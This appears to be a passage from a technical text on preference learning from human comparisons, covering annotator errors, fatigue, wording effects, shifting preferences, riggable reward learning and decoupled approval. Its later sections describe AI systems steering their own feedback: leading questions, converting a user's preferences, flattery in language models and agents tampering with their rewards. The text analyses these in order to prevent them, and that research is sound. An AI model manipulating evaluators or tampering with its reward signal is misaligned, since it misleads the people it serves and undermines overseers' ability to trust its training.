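| All runs look equally bad | Mostly ties and skipped questions from the start | Preferences appear once the queries include a demonstration or a partial success |
| Misaligned queries | The current policy rarely produces the queried clips | The policy improves when queries come from recent runs |
| Narrow sampling | New trajectories are all alike, and the utility predicts comparisons between them well | An audit trajectory beats the current best |
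| Misspecified utility | Confident predictions fail on audit queries, and more answers don't help | A more flexible utility, fitted to the same answers, predicts held-out comparisons better |
| Near-ties | Repeated questions about the best options split almost evenly, as predicted | Varied audit trajectories rarely or never beat the current best |

Accuracy alone can mislead. A utility that predicts only 55% of near-ties correctly may be working perfectly, because people answer near-ties that inconsistently. It is more useful to compare the program's actual accuracy with its predicted accuracy. If the predicted accuracy on audit queries is 80% and the actual accuracy is 65%, about 40 answers are enough to show that the difference is probably not due to chance.

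Grouping the results by type of query also helps. The program with the wrong model of speed is right on average about how often the person chooses the faster option, so its error appears only when the designer separates the queries that involve standing still from the rest.

A loop can stop learning for several reasons at once. For example, a narrow policy may hide a misspecified utility, because a wrong model can still fit a small range of behaviour. Audit queries should therefore continue after the designer has fixed the first problem.

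An audit can confirm a stall by finding better behaviour, but it can't fully confirm convergence. If the current best beats all 100 random audit trajectories and the person makes no mistakes, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of trajectories from the same sources would beat it. Better behaviour may still exist within that 3% or among trajectories the sources never produce.

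## When the questions change the answers

An audit query tests the learned utility only if asking the question does not change the answer. The methods described so far assume this by treating the person as a fixed source of answers, with noise that depends only on the gap in utility. In practice, the program's earlier choices affect how often people make mistakes, and the wording and display of a question affect which option they pick. People's preferences can also change during a long run. A system that could predict these effects might score higher by steering the answers than by learning from them.

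### A program that expects mistakes gets more of them

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues assumed that people never make mistakes when the gap in utility is larger than some threshold. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct answer falls in a straight line and reaches 50% when the gap is zero. The threshold can differ from one answer to the next, and the program treats all values between 0 and M as equally likely. Averaging over them gives, for a gap *z* smaller than M,

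P(correct answer) = 1/2 + (z / 2M) × (1 + log(M/z))

M is the largest gap at which a mistake is possible, so a larger M means a less competent person. Drawing a new threshold for each answer keeps one bad mistake from distorting everything the program learns later. It also allows for several users, or for one who changes their mind. These are the error rates that the formula gives:

| Gap in utility | M = 0.25 | M = 0.5 | M = 1 |
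|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 36% | 42% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 24% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 5% | 17% |

The researchers tested the model in a grid of 25 squares, where half of the robot's attempted moves failed. They set the simulated user's competence, M, to 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and gave the program an estimate of M from the same three values. The estimate was either correct or too low, which left six combinations, and they ran each one 21 times.

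The quality of the learned policy depended mainly on the user's real competence and less on the program's estimate of it. More surprisingly, a user with an M of 0.25 made more mistakes when the program assumed an M of 1 than when it assumed the correct value. The same formula produced the answers both times, so the difference must have come from the questions.

Akrour and colleagues explain this as a self-reinforcing cycle. A program that assumes the user makes many mistakes updates its estimate of the user's utility only a little after each answer. Suppose one candidate utility puts *a* ahead of *b* by 0.1 and another puts *b* ahead by 0.1. The answer "*a*" makes the first candidate 7.6 times as likely relative to the second if the program assumes an M of 0.25, but only twice as likely if it assumes an M of 1. Assuming the larger M therefore slows learning, and the program keeps showing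 poor trajectories. These tend to be close in utility, so the user misjudges them more often, which slows learning further. With a correct estimate of M, the same cycle speeds up learning, because better trajectories are easier to compare.

The program's estimate of the user's competence stayed fixed during each run. If the program had revised that estimate whenever answers contradicted each other, the cycle could have been stronger, because extra mistakes would have lowered the estimate further.

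The evidence for the cycle is narrow. The users were simulated, and only one pair of the published error curves differs solely in the program's estimate of M. In a pole-balancing task, two answers were enough on average whatever the settings, so a cycle had no time to develop. The tests also left out the case where the program overestimates the user's reliability. If the program assumes an M of 0.25 and the real value is 1, the user has a 17% chance of misjudging a gap of 0.3, a mistake the program treats as impossible. If the user made that mistake, the program would rule out the true utility. Akrour and colleagues conclude that a program should trust the user only to a limited extent, but also that distrusting the user leads to more user mistakes.

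In *Interactive Robot Education*, an earlier version of the work, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag answered the queries themselves to teach a small wheeled robot to approach another robot. The robot reached its goal after five answers in all five runs. In one run, the third answer was wrong, and the program assigned the highest value to having nothing in sight, but it recovered after the next answer. These runs show that people make mistakes and that the method can recover from one, but the experiment did not vary the program's estimate of the user's competence. Bıyık and colleagues found that simulated users made fewer mistakes when the selection rule favoured easy questions. This supports the link between questions and errors, but not the whole cycle.

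### Fatigue, attention and position

Error rates could also depend on how many questions a person has already answered. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two of the students also gave long runs of the same label more often as the work went on, a sign that they were labelling without paying attention.

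Besides fatigue, the time between the students' labels is another possible explanation. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute, agreement was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. The later batches took many more days, partly because of university deadlines, so the study cannot separate the effect of long gaps from the effect of having labelled for a long time. Faster work was not associated with lower agreement.

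Studies that ask people to choose between options find smaller effects. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses made 12 choices between shift patterns. Their dislike of losing whole weekends grew stronger with each choice, while their preferences about pay and night work stayed fairly stable. The nurses may have become tired, worked out what they wanted or started answering strategically, and the design gives no way to distinguish these explanations. *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a study of Swedish beef buyers, gave each person 22 choices. It cites a review of five earlier datasets that found no fatigue, and other work in which people learned to draw finer distinctions as they went on. A few dozen comparisons may therefore do little harm, but these studies don't show what happens after thousands.

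The amount of work in each question matters too. For *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people compared street images on several criteria, giving 42,235 comparisons. Showing six criteria at once tired them, so the researchers showed three at a time, which improved engagement.

Inattention is easier to measure. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) mixed in questions with known answers and kept only 264 of 407 submissions. The rejected submissions typically took 4.5 seconds per question, compared with 8.6 for the rest. If the rejected 35% had answered at random, nobody could predict more than about 83% of all the answers, however obvious the questions. Christiano and colleagues' correction, which assumes that one answer in ten is random, would be much too small for such a group.

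Asking people to explain their choices is a poor way to check them. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot responses and then justified the choice. In 200 cases, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. People noticed only 9% of these swaps. Many of their explanations praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

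Wu also found that reward models learned almost nothing when the labels were reversed on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. This matters for active querying because several selection rules favor close pairs. People may also be easier to sway on these pairs, though Wu showed this only for language models acting as judges. Ordinary accuracy tests barely detect the damage from wrong labels. When 10% of all labels were reversed at random, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

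Position can bias answers even when people pay attention. Wu recounts a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds of four to one correspond to a utility gap of 1.39. If the answers in a loop were this biased and the new trajectory always appeared on the favoured side, it would win 80% of comparisons against an equally good current best. The program would then record an improvement of 1.39 that did not exist.

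Randomising the sides removes the false improvement but makes the program underestimate any real one. With the same bias, a trajectory that is better by 1 would win 66% of the time instead of 73%, and the program would estimate the gap as 0.66 instead of 1. If the program records which side each trajectory was on, it can fit the position effect as an extra weight and recover the true gap.

### Changing the answer without changing the preference

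A question can change people's answers without changing their aims. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a delivery game. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They taught participants these rules first, so everyone judged by the same known utility.

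People can sensibly compare short clips by *partial return*, the points scored within each clip, or by *regret*, how far each clip departs from the best possible driving. The two can disagree: a vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from its destination may do better on partial return but worse on regret. Most reward-learning programs are built on the assumption that people judge by partial return, but when the participants had no guidance, their answers fitted regret better.

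The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one standard or the other:

- *Displaying the numbers.* Showing each clip's partial return or regret moved answers towards whichever number people saw. About 40 people took part in each condition.
- *Training people.* Teaching ten people to calculate one of the two measures also worked for both. When the questions then came from an unfamiliar game, training in partial return still worked but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out.
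- *Changing the question.* With nine people per condition, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question written to encourage a third standard significantly moved people towards the regret standard instead.

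Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful. If a program assumes that people judge by partial return, persuading them to do so makes the program's model more accurate. In most conditions, the learned utilities led to near-optimal driving more often, but training people in partial return made the results worse. The same experiments show that people's answers depend on the interface as well as on their preferences. Lambert (2025) notes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that little research exists on how subtle interface changes affect the way people interact with a model.

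What people have already watched can affect their answers as much as the wording of the question. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a single video about what the system could do significantly changed people's later answers. This makes sense if people judge decisions as well as outcomes, since driving towards a narrow gap is a good decision only if the robot steers well. The paper recommends periodically showing people recordings of the latest policy so that their beliefs about it stay accurate. An ordinary loop already does some of this by accident, because every query shows people what the system can do, but they may form the wrong impression if the selection rule picks unusual clips.

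Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people who believe their answers will train a system sometimes deliberately answer against their own judgement to teach it a norm.

### When the preference itself changes

Some evidence suggests that answering questions can change what people prefer. According to Wu, when researchers secretly reversed people's choices between faces, the reversed preferences carried over into later choices. Reversing people's answers on a political survey shifted how they intended to vote. Both effects came from deliberate deception, so they don't show how much ordinary queries change preferences.

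A program that pools all its answers can't represent such a change. Suppose a person prefers a slow delivery robot to a fast one 88% of the time. After watching many fast runs without an accident, they prefer the fast one 88% of the time. With 50 answers from each period, the two speeds win equally often, so the program estimates that speed doesn't matter, although it mattered to the person in both periods. Using only the latest 50 answers would correct this, but estimates from half as many answers have errors about 40% larger.

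Deciding what the system should do is harder than detecting the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard mathematical description of a task to include a person whose preferences can change. At each step there is a state *s* of the world and a *cognitive state* θ, which covers everything that affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action *a* can change both:

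P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so a person can score the same action differently in different states. The task is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under the reward function of every state the person could reach.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob scores this at −100 at first, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later showing at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total becomes positive at the third step, so over any longer period the best policy is to convert him. The original Bob would want the system never to do this, but the converted Bob would want it to continue indefinitely, and the mathematics doesn't determine which of them is right. The same numbers can also describe a case where the influence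 seems desirable.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of how their preferences develop. They then compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can favour changing the person now for higher scores later |
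| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in preferences the person would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Can't help the person develop better preferences, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | May leave the system little it can do |
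| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later steps | One step can be enough to influence someone, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | A version the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | May allow only doing nothing |

The last objective allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. None of the eight objectives both avoids undesirable influence and remains useful in every example.

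Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon leaves too little time for slow forms of influence to work, but it also hides long-term harms, such as the loss of trust in a website that uses clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training language models resembles the final-reward objective, because people judge a response after reading all of it. Flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission can therefore raise the response's score. The paper's examples are deliberately simple and involve no human data. They prove that each objective can fail but don't measure how often it would.

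### Gaining by steering the lesson

Influence becomes a more serious problem if the system benefits from it. Suppose a person wants one of two tasks, each with probability 1/2. Doing the first task when they want it is worth 10, doing the second when they want it is worth 2, and doing the wrong one is worth nothing. With a neutral question, people name the task they want, and the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Suppose a different phrasing makes people name the first task 90% of the time. A system that assumes the answers are accurate calculates 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so it favours the leading question.

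If the phrasing only distorts the answers, people are worse off on average. Half of them want the first task and get it. Another 40% want the second but name the first, and only 10% both want and get the second. The true expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.2, lower than with the neutral question. If the phrasing really does change what people want, 9.2 is correct according to their new preferences, and we again have to decide which preferences should count. The 90% is only for illustration. The wording effects that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured were much smaller, and a phrasing that moved people from 50% to 55% would raise the system's figure only to 6.4.

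*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives general definitions for this kind of problem. It describes a learning process by P(U | h), the probability the process assigns to each utility U after the complete history *h* of actions and observations.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right utility depends only on facts about the environment, which the system's actions can reveal but not alter. If μ stands for one possible environment,

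P(U | h) = Σ P(U | μ) × P(μ | h)

A process is *unriggable* if no policy can change the utility that the system should expect to learn. In other words, the average

Σ P(h | policy) × Σ P(U | h) × U

is the same for every policy, and remains so from any point in the history onwards. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. The phrasing example is riggable, because the neutral question leads to an even mix of the two utilities and the leading question to a mix of 90% and 10%.

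The paper's main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. The child can ask either parent and treats the first answer as final. How to classify this process depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Type of process |
|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each says banker or doctor with equal probability, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
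| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Riggable |

In the first case, asking either parent reveals the same fact. In the third, the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. In the second, each answer has probability 1/2 whomever the child asks, so neither choice of parent favours one career on average. But if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the same environment leads to different careers depending on whom the child asks, so no fact about the environment determines the right career.

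Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process can still be influenceable, but we can always construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected utility after every history, and therefore the same best policy. The constructed process may use different utilities from the original, so its existence does not show that the original learned the right thing.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the program can reverse the goal, so that it will play White when the goal is for Black to win, and Black when the goal is for White to win. Each goal still has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the program would gain by reversing the goal, because losing a game on purpose is easier than winning.

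Riggable processes can lead to choices that are worse by every standard under consideration. Suppose being a banker is worth 10, being a doctor is worth 1, and asking the mother subtracts 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her in the third case, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some reassignment of its utilities makes the best policy sacrifice value in this way.

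They also trained simulated agents in a small grid with two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope, each object representing a career. When both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it valued the two careers equally, so heading straight for the money scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct one. Fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9 by the correct measure.

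### Which premises hold in a comparison loop

The argument that a system will steer its own learning needs four premises:

1. The system rates its actions by the utility it will have learned later, not by its current estimate.
2. Its actions change which utility it learns on average, instead of only revealing the right one.
3. Some of the possible utilities allow higher scores than others.
4. The system can predict these effects, or its training rewards actions that produce them.

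Most comparison loops do not satisfy the first premise for the policy, because each policy update uses the current utility and gives the policy no credit for how its behaviour affects later answers. A selection rule that maximises information gain doesn't satisfy it either, because it rewards certainty rather than high scores. The expected utility of selection does satisfy it, because it scores a query by the utility the person will get after answering.

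The second premise is false within the program's own model, even for that rule. The model assumes that answers depend on a fixed utility, so under the model no query moves the program's beliefs in a particular direction on average. In the earlier two-utility example, the answer "*a*" raises the probability of U₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 and the answer "*b*" lowers it to 0.1. Both answers are equally likely, so the average stays at 0.5. In the real world the premise may well be true, because display, wording and earlier clips affect people's answers.

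The third premise is often true, but for utilities learned from comparisons it depends partly on a convention. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so they can't show that one task is worth 10 on the same scale where another is worth 2. If the designer shifts each utility so that its best achievable score is zero, the system in the phrasing example no longer gains anything by asking the leading question. The process is still riggable, though, and the system could gain from making the answer predictable if that let it prepare in advance.

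The fourth premise is false when a separate selection rule uses a fixed formula and has no control over the wording. Such a rule can change people's answers, but only by accident, as in *Programming by Feedback*. The premise could become true if a designer trained the selection rule on its results. A rule rewarded whenever the learned utility later gave high scores could come to favour leading questions, even without any representation of the person. Rewarding a rule for reducing uncertainty quickly carries a similar risk, because leading questions produce consistent answers.

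Language models are the main exception to this fairly reassuring picture. A model's response is the behaviour being judged, but it can also influence the person judging it. If flattering responses win more comparisons, training makes flattery more likely, even though the model plans nothing beyond the current response. A separate selection rule doesn't prevent this, because it only chooses among responses the model has already written. This resembles the exploitation of scoring errors, except that the person's answer is wrong as well as the learned utility.

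### Remedies and their costs

Armstrong and colleagues propose learning from a counterfactual answer, the one the person would have given if the system had followed a fixed default policy. In the phrasing example, the default could be to ask the neutral question. The system would then gain nothing by asking the leading question, because it would treat the answer only as evidence of what the person would have said to the neutral one. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9, while the ordinary agent made an unnecessary trip to ask and scored 9.5.

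The drawback is that the designer must choose the default policy and the system must predict answers that nobody gave. In the grid, the mother's opinion was correct only because the default policy consulted her. The researchers also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers can't avoid this by fixing everything in advance, because continuing to ask new questions is the main protection against over-optimisation.

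Another approach separates the action that the system takes from the action that the person judges. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) draw two actions independently from the same policy. The system carries out one, and the person scores the other. Suppose a robot can press a button that adds 5 to every score it receives. In ordinary training, pressing the button earns the extra 5. With decoupling, the 5 is added to the score of whichever action the person is judging, so on average it favours no action. In a simulated 3D world, ordinary algorithms learned to tamper with their feedback, while the decoupled ones did the task without tampering.

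The proof assumes that tampering raises all scores by the same amount, and comparisons already cancel such a shift. The proof does not cover leading questions or flattering responses, which raise one option relative to another. The method also requires people to judge an action's long-term consequences without seeing them, and the experiments used simulated approval rather than approval from real people.

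As simpler precautions, designers can keep the wording fixed, randomise which side each option appears on, schedule breaks and include questions with known answers. They can also repeat some early questions late in a run, though each repeat takes the place of a new question. Because the pairs are the same, repeats help to show whether answers changed because people got tired or their preferences shifted, rather than because the questions got harder.

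A designer can test whether wording matters by showing the same pairs to two groups with different phrasings. If one phrasing moves the share choosing an option from 50% to 90%, about 20 answers per group give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a move from 50% to 60% with the same probability takes about 390 answers per group. A designer whose loop teaches a robot from a few dozen answers is therefore unlikely to detect modest influence in that data and has to test the interface separately.
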